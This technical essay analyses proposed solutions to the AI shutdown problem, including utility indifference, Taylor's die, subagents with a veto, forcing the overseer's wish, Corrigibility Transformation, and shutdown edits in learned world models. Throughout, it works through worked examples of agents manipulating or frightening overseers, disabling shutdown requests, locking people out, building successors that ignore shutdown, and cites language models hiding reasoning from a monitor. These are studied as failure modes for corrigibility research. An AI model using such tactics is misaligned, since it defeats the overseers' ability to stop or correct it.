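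The instruction "use do" is therefore incomplete. The designer must also keep the facts known at the moment of shutdown, and a learned world model can lose some of them unnoticed. Suppose a latent edit meant only to lift the button also partly erases the model's record of the toss, so that heads has a probability of one in ten in the rollout. The arm is then worth 5.5, and the agent will build it if the loss from building it is less than 0.5. Even when the facts are kept, the agent can still have reasons to manipulate people. The warehouse robot's calculation kept the slow day fixed, but the robot still gained by hiding slow days when its overseer reacted to a failed order.

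### Earlier and later corrections that keep the history

Armstrong's original proposal already kept the facts fixed. It grouped possible worlds by their history up to the event that triggers shutdown and computed the correction separately within each group. Worlds with heads and worlds with tails fall into different groups, so the calculation compares tails worlds only with other tails worlds. Soares and colleagues instead pool every case that follows the same first action, and the arm exploits this pooling.

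If the arm never fails, grouping by history leaves no world with an unpressed button in the tails group, and the calculation divides zero by zero. Armstrong warned of this problem and recommended a quantum measurement as the trigger partly because both results then remain possible in every group. An intervention instead avoids the problem by supplying the missing world, in which the coin lands tails and the button stays unpressed.

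Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, also compute the correction from the actual history. Their agent switches from one reward function to another at a set time. At the switch, it receives a correction equal to the most it could still have expected from the old reward, given everything observed so far, minus what it now expects from the new one. They prove that such an agent acts optimally for the old reward before the switch and for the new one afterwards. If a coin had already landed tails, that would be part of the history, and the first term of the correction would be 0.

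They illustrate the problem with a robot at a concert. It is supposed to give wristbands at the door to guests who are old enough to drink, and it later serves drinks at the bar. It earns 1 for serving a guest with a wristband. Humans check one guest in a hundred, and the robot loses 1 if the check shows that it misjudged the guest's age. If the robot adds up its rewards, it gives everybody a wristband, because this earns 0.99 per guest on average, against about 0.50 for going by how old people look. With the correction, the later sales cancel out when it decides about wristbands, so it goes by how old people look.

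### Successors that don't shut down

Putting do(not pressed) into the correction, even with the facts kept, gives the agent no reason to ensure that the machines it builds also shut down. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for a building site's heavy machinery. Suppose that making the machinery obey the button would lower the value of normal operation from 10 to 9.99. A press leads to a shutdown worth 0 if the machinery obeys, and to a disaster worth −1,000 under U_S if it doesn't.

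With obedient machinery, the agent's utility after a press is 0 + (9.99 − 0), or 9.99. With disobedient machinery, it is −1,000 + (10 + 1,000), or 10. The agent therefore chooses disobedient machinery to save 0.01. Their Theorem 6 shows that, in general, the agent prefers the slightest gain in normal operation to any improvement in how shutdown goes.

The compensation for a bad shutdown comes from the subtracted term of the correction, −E[U_S | pressed; a1]. Changing "not pressed" to do(not pressed) affects only the other term, so it doesn't remove the compensation. Soares and colleagues expected this flaw to be harder to fix than the arm because they had asked the agent to behave exactly like a U_N maximiser until the button is pressed. A U_N maximiser wouldn't put any resources into obedient machinery. They also didn't want the agent to put obedience above everything else, because it might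 then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

Carey and Everitt list conditions under which the formula would still be safe. One is that the agent can obey at the second step regardless of what it did at the first, which assumes away the problem of successors. Another is that every instruction always has some chance of being given, because otherwise the averages over pressed and unpressed cases would be undefined.

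Two of the other designs avoid the problem of successors. One is Armstrong's original version, according to Soares and colleagues, although it still makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. The other evaluates the whole plan under the do operator. Carey and Everitt explain that this agent doesn't build machines that won't shut down, because it also plans for a forced shutdown request.

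### Whether causing a shutdown is always a fault

The arm counts as a failure partly because Soares and colleagues forbid the agent to cause a press. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, also forbids this, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) includes the ban when restating the 2015 requirements. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad drops the ban because encouraging shutdown may not be undesirable when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. Thorstad's version of the problem covers only such circumstances. The agent must shut down on request, must not try to prevent the request, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently.

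This reasoning doesn't justify moving the arm in the coin case. The coin has already landed when the arm moves, and shutting down neither changes the result nor prevents any harm. The agent gains only because the correction credits it with heads.

Thorstad's point becomes a good one if we change the example slightly. Suppose the agent has started machinery that only the button can stop, and after tails the machinery will do damage valued at −100 unless somebody presses the button. Shutdown is worth 0. Without any correction, watching is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45 and building the arm is worth 5, so we would want this agent to build the arm.

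The formula of Soares and colleagues also favours the arm here, at a value of 10, but it gave the same value when there was no damage to prevent. The correction that keeps the facts fails in the opposite way, because it makes the arm and watching equally good, at −45, even when there is damage to prevent. Undoing the press after tails lets the machinery run, so the correction brings the agent's payoff down to −100. An agent with this correction therefore has no reason to get itself stopped, even when stopping would prevent a disaster by its own standards. This drawback of indifference does not appear in the plain coin case.

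Dropping the ban has a drawback too. Suppose an agent responds to bad luck by starting something catastrophic so that people will ask it to shut down. It doesn't prevent the request and it complies, so it meets Thorstad's first two conditions. If its goal is the combined utility of Soares and colleagues, it is also pursuing that goal competently. This matters less for Thorstad, who is assessing arguments for existential risk, than for somebody designing an agent.

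Thorstad also argues that a request to stop should change what the agent believes, because human interference is a credible sign that continuing could end very badly. But a request is evidence of danger only if the agent didn't engineer it. If the agent built an arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails, a press by that arm is no evidence of danger, and if the agent frightened the programmers on purpose, their press shows only that it succeeded in frightening them.

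A narrower permission would handle the coin and the machinery correctly by letting the agent bring about a shutdown only when, with the facts held fixed, stopping leaves the world better than carrying on. The machinery passes this test because stopping is worth 0 and carrying on is worth −100, while the coin fails because tails is worth 0 either way. The test would have to apply to the agent's whole plan from before its first action, since otherwise the agent could start the machinery just to be allowed to have it stopped.

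## Schemes that force the button and leave the overseer's wish

Jessica Taylor's version of indifference uses a die roll instead of a correction term. Someone may press the button at one particular time, and the die has three possible results. With a tiny probability ε it lands on "block", and a hidden mechanism keeps the button up even if someone pushes it. With the same probability it lands on "press", and the mechanism pushes the button down by itself. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent can see whether the button is down, but not how the die landed.

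When the button works normally, the agent's utility is zero. On "block" it is q × U_N, and on "press" it is (1 − q) × U_S, where q is a weight between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The agent's expected utility is then

ε × (q × E[U_N | do(not pressed)] + (1 − q) × E[U_S | do(pressed)]).

The die imitates a do-intervention because nothing in the world influences how it lands. An unpressed button is usually evidence about what the overseer has seen, but when the die blocks the press, it is evidence only of how the die landed. The average of U_N over the "block" cases therefore equals the average under do(not pressed). Medical trials assign treatments at random for the same reason.

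The agent gains nothing by pushing the button or guarding it, because the only cases that count are "block", where the button stays up whoever pushes it, and "press", where it goes down whoever guards it. The agent still obeys an ordinary press. Once the button is down, the agent's actions can affect its utility only if the die pressed it, so the agent does what is best by U_S. The agent must not see the die's result. If it knew the button was working normally, its utility would be zero whatever it did, and it would have no reason to shut down.

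Taylor expects the agent to gather resources and put off important decisions before the button press, since it will soon learn which goal to pursue. The agent also has a reason to build machines that shut down. In the building-site example, obedient machinery reduced the value of normal work by 0.01 and prevented a disaster worth −1,000. With q at 0.5, and leaving out the factor ε, obedient machinery is worth 4.995 and disobedient machinery −495. The agent prefers disobedient machinery only if q is above about 0.99999. This fits Taylor's remark that a q very close to 1 brings back a variant of utility indifference.

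### An overseer with a dead button

The die affects the button but not what the overseer wants. If she wanted to stop the agent, she still does after the die lands on "block", but she finds that the button won't move. This rarely happens, but the agent plans as if it were common, which Taylor found causes two problems.

One problem with these schemes is that the agent accepts bad bets. Suppose the overseer reaches for the button on half of all days, and somebody offers the agent a bet that counts only if the button stays up. The agent wins 2 if she reached for it and loses 1 if she didn't. In the "block" cases, she reaches for the button half the time and it always stays up, so the agent values the bet at 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and accepts. In reality, the button nearly always goes down when she reaches for it, so the agent almost never wins and loses 1 on half of all days.

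The other problem is that an overseer who finds that the button doesn't work may try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. The agent therefore gains by making sure in advance that she won't want to stop it, as in the case of the warehouse overseer who cut the power by hand.

Making the die's interference rarer doesn't help. The factor ε multiplies the agent's whole utility, so it shrinks what the agent gains by manipulating the overseer and what it loses by doing so in the same proportion. If ε is one in a million, the agent still manipulates her every day, and on nearly all days her button works but she no longer wants to press it. People could promise not to use other means of shutdown when the button fails, but Taylor considers this brittle and unrealistic. Taylor would prefer a scheme without causal counterfactuals, but doubts whether one exists.

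### Two subagents with a veto

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, keep both forced futures but assign each to a separate subagent instead of adding up their values. The normal subagent maximises U_N as if the button were certain to stay up, and the shutdown subagent maximises U_S as if the button were certain to go down. Both subagents plan as if nothing in the world caused the button's position. Either one can veto an action, in which case the AI takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

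The subagents can make binding agreements, and Wentworth and Lorell expect them to bet all their influence on the button. The normal subagent agrees to give up control if the button is pressed, and the shutdown subagent agrees to give it up if the button is not pressed. Each treats the case in which it gives up control as impossible, so it expects to lose nothing. The AI then pursues U_S if the button is pressed and U_N if it is not.

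The veto protects against disobedient successors more firmly than a weighted sum does. If the default is worth 0 by U_S and disobedient machinery is worth −1,000, the shutdown subagent blocks the machinery, however much the normal subagent would gain. But this protection depends on the default. A plan that is no worse than the default by U_S can pass, even if it creates a successor that only maximises U_N. If doing nothing is already the best outcome by U_S, the shutdown subagent vetoes everything else.

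One commenter thought the subagents would conspire to control the button, and gave an example with three equally likely cases. In the first two, the button is pressed or not pressed, and both utilities are 0. In the third, the AI gains control of the button, U_N is 6 and U_S is −6. If the AI then leaves the button up, E[U_N | not pressed] is 3 and E[U_S | pressed] is 0. If it presses the button, these expectations are 0 and −3. Both subagents do better if the AI leaves the button up, so they agree to do that.

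A reply pointed out that the commenter had used conditioning. Under do, neither subagent's plan includes a way to affect the button, so taking control of it changes neither average. The commenter accepted this. But the conspiracy would return if the subagents planned with a latent edit that amounted to conditioning.

### Objections to the subagents

Several commenters objected that each subagent plans using a false belief. The AI would bet that the button's state doesn't depend on whether anyone pushes it, which is Taylor's problem again. It might also be hard to keep a subagent's belief about shutdown false without distorting its other beliefs. Someone replied in the thread that the subagents needn't believe anything false, because the do-intervention is part of their planning, not their world model. This answers the worry about other beliefs but not the one about bets, since a bookmaker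 profits from what the AI does, whatever it believes.

A possible patch adds a third subagent that has no preferences about what the AI does and only tries to make money by betting against the other two, using the unedited world model. This would move the AI's betting odds back towards the truth. Nobody in the thread could say whether it would also bring back a reason to influence the button.

Another commenter asked what would happen to the signal that carries the button's state to the AI. The reply was that both subagents want an accurate signal, since each is certain that the button will be in the state that favours it. This works if the scheme forces the button. If it forces the signal instead, neither subagent needs the equipment that carries the signal, so an AI that copies itself may leave that equipment out, and the copy would never learn of a real press.

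Even when the button itself is forced, the subagents have no reason to protect anything causally upstream of it. The shutdown subagent would not veto removing the button, because it plans as if the button will be pressed anyway. Wentworth and Lorell also accept that their AI wouldn't particularly care if its actions happened to kill the human operators.

The veto may also block useful investments. In one commenter's example, the default action yields 0 at every step, while investing yields −1 at first and 10 at every later step. The shutdown subagent is certain that shutdown comes at the second step, so it compares −1 with 0 and vetoes the investment. The reply was that U_S is a separate function and need not include that loss. But U_S must account for machinery that keeps running after a shutdown, and many long-term investments consist of such machinery, so a carefully designed U_S would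 still block some of them.

Each subagent also plans around an overseer whose wish may not match the button. In the normal subagent's plan, the button stays up even if she wants to stop the AI, so this subagent still gains by pacifying her. In the shutdown subagent's plan, the AI may be stopped when she wants it to run. If she would then restart it, as in the warehouse, the shutdown subagent gains when she wants a shutdown. Wentworth and Lorell argue only that the AI won't manipulate the button's state, and they call this the least certain of their claims.

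### Forcing the wish instead

The forum post *Stop button* forces whether people want to press the button, rather than forcing the button itself. The AI scores each plan in two imagined futures and adds the scores. In one future, somebody tries to press the button, and the plan scores well if the button goes down and the AI shuts down soon afterwards. In the other, nobody ever tries to press it, and the AI scores the plan by its normal goal.

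To compare this with forcing the button, suppose normal work and a proper shutdown are each worth 10. The overseer wants a shutdown half the time, and if she wants one and the robot keeps running, she finds another way to stop it and the robot loses 4. The table shows the sum of the values of the two forced futures.

| What the robot does first | Button forced | Wish forced |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her and the button alone | 18 | 20 |
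| Persuades her never to want a shutdown | 20 | 20 |
| Locks her out of the room with the button | 18 | 10 |
| Presses the button itself | 18 | 10 |

If the scheme forces the button, the robot gains 2 by persuading the overseer and loses nothing by locking her out. If the scheme forces her wish instead, the robot gains nothing by persuading her, because the forcing determines what she wants in each future. It also loses 10 by locking her out, because her wish can stop the robot only if she can reach the button. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the button working, which it lacks when the button is forced.

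This is close to Lewis's miracle in Nixon's brain, and it can produce a strange overseer. In the future where she never wants a shutdown, she doesn't want one even if the robot has just driven into one of her colleagues. The proposer accepts that, as a result, the prospect of being shut down gives the AI no reason to please people.

The proposer lists other flaws. The AI may watch people closely for signs that they want a shutdown, so that it can press the button for them more reliably than they could. It has a reason to keep people alive, since only living people can press the button, but it might keep them in terrible conditions. It also has no reason to make its machines stop when it shuts down. In one of the proposer's scenarios, the AI shuts down on request while its drones go on to kill everyone, and both scores are high. This last flaw comes from scoring only the AI's own shutdown,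 and would remain wherever in the model the intervention was made.

Forcing the overseer's wish also requires a world model in which the designer can locate that wish. The proposer suggests learning one model of physics and another of how people act, connected only through people's bodies, so that the designer can replace the people with ones who want a shutdown. The latent state of an ordinary world model has no such division. The replacements must go about pressing the button as real people would, or the AI may learn to accept shutdown only from people who behave oddly.

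### Would the agent notice that no force is acting?

A critic in the comments tested the scheme with a story about two days. On Monday nobody wants to stop the AI, but its prospects have worsened and a shutdown would now score higher than carrying on. It could frighten people into wanting one, but it doesn't, because only a wish imposed by the intervention counts. On Tuesday the AI starts building something that will kill everyone, and people do want to stop it. This wish also has ordinary causes, so it doesn't count either, and the AI locks the doors. The critic asked how Tuesday's wish could count without giving the AI a reason to cause such a wish on Monday.

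The proposer's answer was to train the AI in simulated runs where people could be forced to want a shutdown at any point, including after the AI had done something alarming. If people already want a shutdown, forcing them to want one changes nothing, so a forced wish and an ordinary one can look identical. An AI that locked its doors would do badly in every run where people tried to stop it, whether or not they had a reason.

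The critic replied that the AI could frighten people at the start of a run to test whether they would go for the button. If they didn't, the AI would conclude that nobody ever would and pursue its normal goal without regard to the button. The proposer tried to block this by having the forcing begin late in some runs, so that the AI could infer little from people staying calm at the start.

The critic's deeper objection was that what people want depends on what the AI does in reality, but never in training. A capable AI would notice that wishes were no longer being forced, and what it had learned about forced wishes would then not guarantee its behavior. The proposer expected a neural network to learn that people's wishes for a shutdown were an exception to the usual rules, but admitted underestimating the problem.

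The proposer and the critic came closest to agreement on a version in which the AI plans as if a random process, independent of its actions, sets how much people want a shutdown at each moment. If that desire ever passes a threshold, the AI's goal is to shut down. Otherwise it has its normal goal. The critic found no quick way to break this version and counted it as progress, but doubted that training would produce such an AI. The AI would also still plan on the false assumption that its actions don't affect what people want. The proposer imagined someone offering it a $100,000 bet on whether a very dangerous act would get it shut down. Because of that assumption, the AI would go ahead with the act.

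Whether the AI would notice the missing force therefore depends on how the designer builds the force in. If the AI only learned about forced wishes in training, it can find out that training is over. A designer could instead have it calculate two futures every time it chooses an action, one where people want to stop it and one where they don't. The proposer mentioned a variant that always prepares for both. On Tuesday such an AI would give locked doors a score of zero in the future where people want to stop it, whatever had actually made them want to. It wouldn't need to work out whether a force was acting, because both futures would always count. A latent edit could supply these futures if it changed the wish and left its causes alone.

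### Forcing the request

Carey and Everitt call Taylor's approach causal indifference. Their version also adds up two forced futures, but it forces the human's request, which lies between the wish and the shutdown. Their running example is a chatbot that tries to keep a person talking. Forcing the request doesn't change whether the person values the conversation, so the imagined person may ask the chatbot to stop while enjoying the conversation, or let the chatbot continue while wanting it to stop. The person has no other way to stop the chatbot in this example, so Taylor's problem of the dead button can't arise.

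Carey and Everitt use causal indifference to pursue a standard they call shutdown instructability, which has three requirements. The agent must be obedient, meaning that it would shut down if a request were forced, even in circumstances where the human would never make one. It must ensure that the human is vigilant. It must also be cautious, meaning that shutting it down at any time does no net harm, which rules out an agent that avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference meets this standard if U_S penalizes failure to shut down heavily enough, some obedient plan exists, and the agent's preferred plans already ensure vigilance and caution. Utility indifference, even under stronger assumptions, guarantees obedience only to requests that actually arise.

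The condition about vigilance matters a great deal, as one of their examples shows. A person is equally likely to want a shutdown or not, and manipulation can keep her from asking for one she wants. The agent also does slightly better on its normal goal if it manipulates her, whatever she then requests. For example, a chatbot might flatter people because flattery keeps them talking, and the flattery might also cloud their judgement. The causally indifferent agent manipulates her, although it gains nothing from the effect on her request. When she fails to ask for a shutdown she wants, the result is worth −4 to her. On average the agent's plan is worth −0.25, while shutting down would have been worth 0.

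### Forcing the agent's own refusal

*Corrigibility Transformation* intervenes on the agent's own response to an update, although it describes its method as predicting reward "conditional on costlessly preventing updates", which sounds like conditioning. An update is a shutdown or a change of goal that people request through an agreed channel. Each of the agent's actions includes a decision to accept or refuse any update that arrives while it acts. The agent predicts how well an action would serve its original goal if it refused. It receives that prediction as its reward whether it refuses or accepts, plus a small bonus if it accepts. Setting its decision to "refuse" gives the agent no new information about whether a request will come, so this is a do-intervention.

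Suppose a robot can drive straight to its target, past a point where it gets a shutdown request half the time, or take a detour to disable the requests. If it refuses updates, the direct route is worth 10 and the detour 9. With a bonus of 0.1, driving straight and accepting updates scores 10.1, while the detour scores at most 9.1, so the robot goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked. The method worked in the paper's experiments with small grid worlds of this kind. A prompt based on it also sharply reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to escape a monitor that could have them shut down.

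The imagined overseer still wants her update after the robot refuses it. The method assumes that the robot loses nothing by refusing, and this assumption has to cover her reaction. If her reaction makes the robot lose 3, the direct route is worth 10 − 0.5 × 3 = 8.5 when the robot refuses. With the bonus it scores 8.6, so the robot takes the detour and disables the requests. The robot does this even though it would have accepted every request, because it plans for the reaction of an overseer it has refused.

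### An edit drawn as a diagram

All these schemes need somebody to know which variable changes when the button is forced. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, makes the change explicitly in a causal diagram. The agent learns a model of the real world, and the designer uses it to build a planning world by removing some of the diagram's arrows or changing where they start. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and then performs it in the real one.

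For a stop button, Holtman has the agent plan in an imagined world where the overseer can press the button but the agent carries on. The overseer in that world wants whatever she would have wanted anyway. The agent's goal gives it no direct reason to prevent a press or to obey one. In the real world, a separate rule halts the agent once the button is down.

People's beliefs about the button can still give the agent an indirect reason to control it. Suppose an agent whose goal is to make paperclips considers threatening people until they help. If the people in the planning world believe the button works, they may be harder to threaten while they can reach it. Blocking their access to the button would then make the threat more effective, even though the button does nothing in that world.

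Holtman's other main design has a terminal through which people can replace the agent's reward function. An agent that plans with an unedited diagram can either make ten paperclips or type in a new function that gives it a reward of 10^10000, and it chooses the new function. Holtman therefore redraws the arrows so that today's function scores all future steps in the planning world. Typing in a new function then gains the agent nothing, so it makes paperclips. But the people in the planning world now have a terminal that doesn't work, and in simulations from Holtman's earlier work they end up physically attacking the agent. Taylor's dead button has the same effect on the overseer.

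A general test for such leftover incentives is whether a path of arrows leads from the agent's decisions through a variable to the agent's utility. If there is no such path, the agent gains nothing by influencing that variable. Holtman's redrawn diagram has no path through the terminal's later signals, but it still has paths through the people who use the terminal and through the terminal's metal, which the agent could turn into paperclips. Taylor's die removes the path through the button but leaves one that runs from the agent's behaviour through the overseer's wish to whatever else she might do. Forcing the wish removes that path as well.

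Holtman also considers editing the imagined people's circumstances by giving them weapons or allies that real people lack, so that the agent expects to lose a fight and doesn't start one. With the terminal design, this might make the real agent more dangerous, since the imagined people already have a reason to attack it. The designer could instead delete real weapons from the planning world, which leaves the agent unprepared for them.

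None of this makes the agent build successors that stop. Its planning world contains only its normal goal, and a stop button on a successor would interfere with that goal. One of Holtman's safety rules halts the agent if the utility it predicts for itself exceeds a set limit, which may happen before it finishes a very powerful successor. A weaker successor could stay under the limit and keep running after the agent stops. Taylor's agent and the two subagents do better because they also plan for the button being pressed.

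To add or delete weapons, the designer needs a planning world that people can read, such as a list of objects with their positions and movements. Holtman also allows for planning worlds that are almost black boxes, where the designer can read the predicted sensor values and little else. A learned latent state is usually like this. An engineer can still change its numbers, but has no diagram showing whether the change affects the button, the request or the overseer's wish.

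## An edit learned from ordinary shutdown records

An engineer who has a learned world model and a log of past episodes, but no causal diagram, can still force a shutdown in several ways. The resulting counterfactual depends on where in the model the shutdown is forced and on what the log contains. Dreamer is a convenient example because its parts have separate functions. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version, DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with one set of settings and improves its behaviour by training on futures that its world model predicts.

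At every step, Dreamer's world model computes a new memory from the old memory, the last action and a compact summary of the last camera image. When a new image arrives, an encoder combines it with the memory and samples a new summary. During a rollout there are no new images, so a predictor samples the summary from the memory alone. The memory and the summary make up the latent state. Small networks called heads use this state to predict the image, the reward and whether the episode continues.

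Suppose the warehouse robot has such a model, and its log holds 1,000 episodes. The overseer ordered a stop in 100 of them, and the robot always obeyed. In 9 of the other 900, or 1%, a fault stopped it. It ran to the end in the remaining 891.

### Overriding the continue head

The simplest way to force a shutdown is to replace the output of the continue head, c, which is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. Dreamer computes the value of an imagined step as its reward plus γ × c × (the value of what follows), where γ is 0.997. If the engineer sets c to 0, the step's value is just its reward.

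Nothing else changes, because the memory doesn't take the head's output as an input. The rollout contains the same images whatever c is. The robot goes on carrying crates, and the overseer, who has given no order, goes on watching it. This edit doesn't change the overseer's decision, as an intervention shouldn't, but it also leaves out the shutdown's effects, such as someone walking over to the stopped robot.

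The override also fixes the value of every shutdown at 0 from that step on, and fixed values give an agent reasons to prevent or cause shutdown. This can happen without an override if the log marks each shutdown as a true ending. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lunar lander under an overseer with an emergency stop. In one test they gave no reward or penalty for being stopped, so the lander should have kept its initial behaviour. When the training data marked stops as endings rather than interruptions, the lander learned to avoid them anyway, and its success rate collapsed. The lander had no world model, but a continue head trained on such data would put the same zeros into Dreamer's sums.

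Setting c to 1 after an order comes closer to a real counterfactual. The memory still holds the order and the later steps now count, so the edit gives an interventional reading of "had I not shut down". But if every shutdown ends an episode, the log has no record of what follows an order. The model has to extrapolate how the overseer treats a robot that ignores her, which can affect the robot's incentives.

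### Feeding in an image of a stopped robot

The engineer could instead make up a camera image from a robot that has shut down and give it to the encoder as if it had just arrived. The encoder has learned to infer whatever helps predict images, and shutdowns in the log usually follow an order, so it revises its estimate of the overseer's decision. This is approximately conditioning on the image, since a trained encoder only approximates exact inference.

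The revision depends on what the memory already holds. If the overseer looked content a moment ago, so that an order and a fault each had a one-in-a-thousand chance at the next step, the image makes an order about 50% likely. If a crate had just slipped and an order already had a 50% chance, the image makes an order 99.9% likely. In both cases the past stays fixed up to the last image and only her latest decision changes, so this is a backtracking counterfactual that goes back one step.

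The made-up image must not show the order. If the engineer copies the image from a real shutdown in which the overseer has her hand raised, the encoder will detect the order directly instead of inferring it.

A shutdown can also enter the model as the robot's own action, "stop", though this is not necessarily an intervention. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes sequence models that treat their own actions as evidence about the task, and calls the resulting errors delusions. If the robot in the log stopped mostly when ordered, the action "stop" is evidence of an order. The problem disappears if no hidden factor influences both the action and what follows. In the warehouse, before the action "stop" is entered, the latent state must already show whether an order was given.

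### Adding a shutdown vector

The third method changes the latent state directly. The engineer averages the latent states of robots that have shut down, subtracts the average for robots that are running, and adds the difference to the current state. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) calls this difference of means a widely used technique for language models.

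To see what the vector contains, let z be the whole latent state and suppose that

z = m + D·d + S·s + noise.

Here D is 1 if the overseer gave an order and 0 if she didn't, and S is 1 if the robot has shut down and 0 if it is running. The vectors d and s are the marks that an order and a shutdown leave on the state, and m is the average state without either. The noise averages to zero in both groups. The two averages are then

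- shut down: m + s + P(D|S=1)·d
- running: m + P(D|S=0)·d

and their difference is

s + [P(D|S=1) − P(D|S=0)]·d.

The engineer wanted s alone, but adding the vector to a running robot's state adds both a shutdown and part of an order. The bracket gives the size of that part. In the log, 100 of the 109 shutdowns followed an order and none of the 891 running episodes contained one, so the bracket is 100/109 − 0, or 0.917.

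| What the records contain | Share of shutdowns with an order | Share of running episodes with an order | Amount of order in the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders in 10% of episodes, always obeyed; no faults | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same orders; faults in 1% of the rest | 0.917 | 0 | 0.917 |
| The same orders; faults in 10% of the rest | 0.526 | 0 | 0.526 |
| Orders obeyed nine times in ten; faults in 1% of the rest | 0.909 | 0.011 | 0.898 |
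| A coin decides every shutdown, whatever the overseer orders | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Logs from more obedient and reliable robots therefore give worse vectors. If the robots always obey and never have faults, orders and shutdowns always occur together, so nothing in the log could separate d from s. The trained model might not even have separate directions for them.

The additive form is a simplification, but there is some evidence to support it. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) found that two world models trained on the video games Breakout and Pong both represented the game state roughly linearly. Interventions on those representations confirmed that the models used them. It is therefore reasonable to expect an order to change the representation by a roughly constant amount, but this doesn't show that the effects of an order and a shutdown simply add up.

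The vector also doesn't depend on the history, whereas the encoder's output does. It adds 0.917 of an order whether the overseer looked content or a crate had just slipped. If she has already given an order and the robot is about to stop, the edited state contains 1.917 orders, an amount no training episode contained.

To estimate what would have happened "had I not shut down", an engineer would subtract the vector. After an ordered shutdown, this leaves m + 0.083·d, which has almost no trace of the order and is close to the backtracking history where the robot ran because nobody told it to stop. After a fault, subtraction leaves m − 0.917·d. The order component is then negative, and it is unclear what the model would predict from that state.

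### What the vector does to the robot's incentives

Every correlate of shutdown enters the vector in the same way, with its own bracket. In the earlier warehouse calculation, the slow day was the important one because it determined the score. Suppose a slow day has its own direction in the latent state, and the predicted score falls steadily from 10 to 4 along that direction.

With plain behaviour, every shutdown day is slow, and so are 10 of the 90 running days, so the bracket for the slow day is 1 − 10/90, or 0.889. Subtracting the vector from a shutdown day leaves 0.111 of a slow day, which scores 10 − 6 × 0.111 = 9.33, the same score as conditioning on "not shut down" gave.

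The two results match because subtracting the difference between the two averages moves the average shutdown state onto the average running state. If the score is a linear function of the state, the edited days must have the same average score as running days. If the robot alarms its overseer into stopping it on every slow day, and the engineer recomputes the vector from those records, the bracket becomes 1 and the edited days score 10. The robot then has the same incentive to provoke the overseer as it has under conditioning.

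Keeping the old vector helps only a little. If the engineer computes it once, from records of plain behaviour, every shutdown day has an edited score of 9.33. The robot's overall value is then 8.8 + 1.07q, where q is the probability that she orders a stop on a slow day. This value rises from 9.33 with plain behaviour to 9.87 when the robot alarms her. Backtracking gives the same values if the weight w on a good day is 0.889. The figures would differ in a real network, whose predictions are not linear, but a vector that contains part of a good day will still tend to overvalue "had I not shut down".

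### Removing the order from the vector

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of contamination in language models in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They computed vectors for ten concepts, of the kind an engineer might add to make a model write about a subject, using a variant of the difference of means that subtracts the average over all concepts. They did this once with balanced examples and once with examples of which about 90% came from a single group of topics. The vectors from the skewed examples pointed largely along the unwanted topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.849, where 1 would mean the same direction. The steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 with the balanced examples to 0.306 with the skewed ones.

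When Xenos and colleagues deleted the topic's direction from the vector, the score recovered to 0.583. An engineer could delete d from the shutdown vector in the same way, but would need to know d, and would lose part of s if the two directions overlapped. Xenos and colleagues also propose a filter that doesn't need topic labels. It removes directions along which other classes of examples vary more than the target class does, and it brought the score to 0.543. The filter would probably not remove d, because the running episodes in the log never contain the order and so vary less along d than shutdowns do.

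The comparison could also be limited to episodes without an order. The log has 9 faults and 891 running episodes of this kind. D is 0 in both groups, so the difference between their averages is s alone. This requires reliable labels for orders, and an average of 9 examples is noisy. If most of the faults came from a flat battery, the vector would add a flat battery instead of an order, and the imagined overseer would respond to the battery.

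The engineer can avoid both problems by letting a coin decide in some episodes whether the robot shuts down, regardless of the overseer's orders. Orders, slow days and flat batteries are then equally common among the coin's shut-down and running episodes, so the bracket is 0 for each of them and only s remains. The coin does for the training records what Taylor's die did for the agent's utility. But the engineer has to average over the coin's episodes alone. If a fair coin decides a tenth of all episodes and the engineer pools them with the ordinary ones, the bracket only falls from 0.917 to 0.64.

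The same difficulty arises when a world model learns the effects of an agent's own actions. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an agent visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1 and hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, so hugging whichever bear appears has an expected reward of 0.25. But if the agent has mostly hugged teddies and run from grizzlies, a model that predicts reward from actions without information about which bear the agent met learns to predict a reward of almost 1 for hugging. The agent then goes into the forest, even though staying at home would give a reward of 0.6.

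Rezende and colleagues point out that the bias vanishes if the agent's actions are independent of the bear, as the coin is independent of the overseer, but that this takes an enormous amount of training data in a complex environment. They prefer to give the model a variable that carries all the influence of the hidden state on the action, and to average over its values. In the warehouse, that variable could be the order signal the robot receives. The method requires every combination of signal and action to have some chance of occurring, and a perfectly obedient robot doesn't meet this requirement because it never runs after an order.

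More ordinary records wouldn't solve the problem. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, restates the standard causal inference result that accurate passive prediction doesn't determine what would happen under an intervention unless the designer adds interventions, causal assumptions or similar constraints. With a million ordinary episodes, we could estimate the bracket more precisely, but it would still be 0.917.

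### Drift back to the usual cause

Even if the engineer finds s exactly and the edit adds no order, the rollout may introduce one. Adding s to the state of a running robot gives "shut down, no order", which occurs in only 9 of the 1,000 training episodes, while "shut down, order" occurs in 100. Because the dynamics were learned mostly from ordered shutdowns, they may move the state back towards one during the rollout, so that the imagined overseer has given an order. This is a hypothesis, and there appears to be no published test of it.

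The model could restore the order in two ways. Its memory might gradually lose the information about whether an order came. For a stopped robot with an unknown history, the best estimate of the probability that an order came is 91.7%, so restoring the order would then be statistically reasonable. The network might also wrongly map unfamiliar states to nearby familiar ones, even when the memory still records whether an order came.

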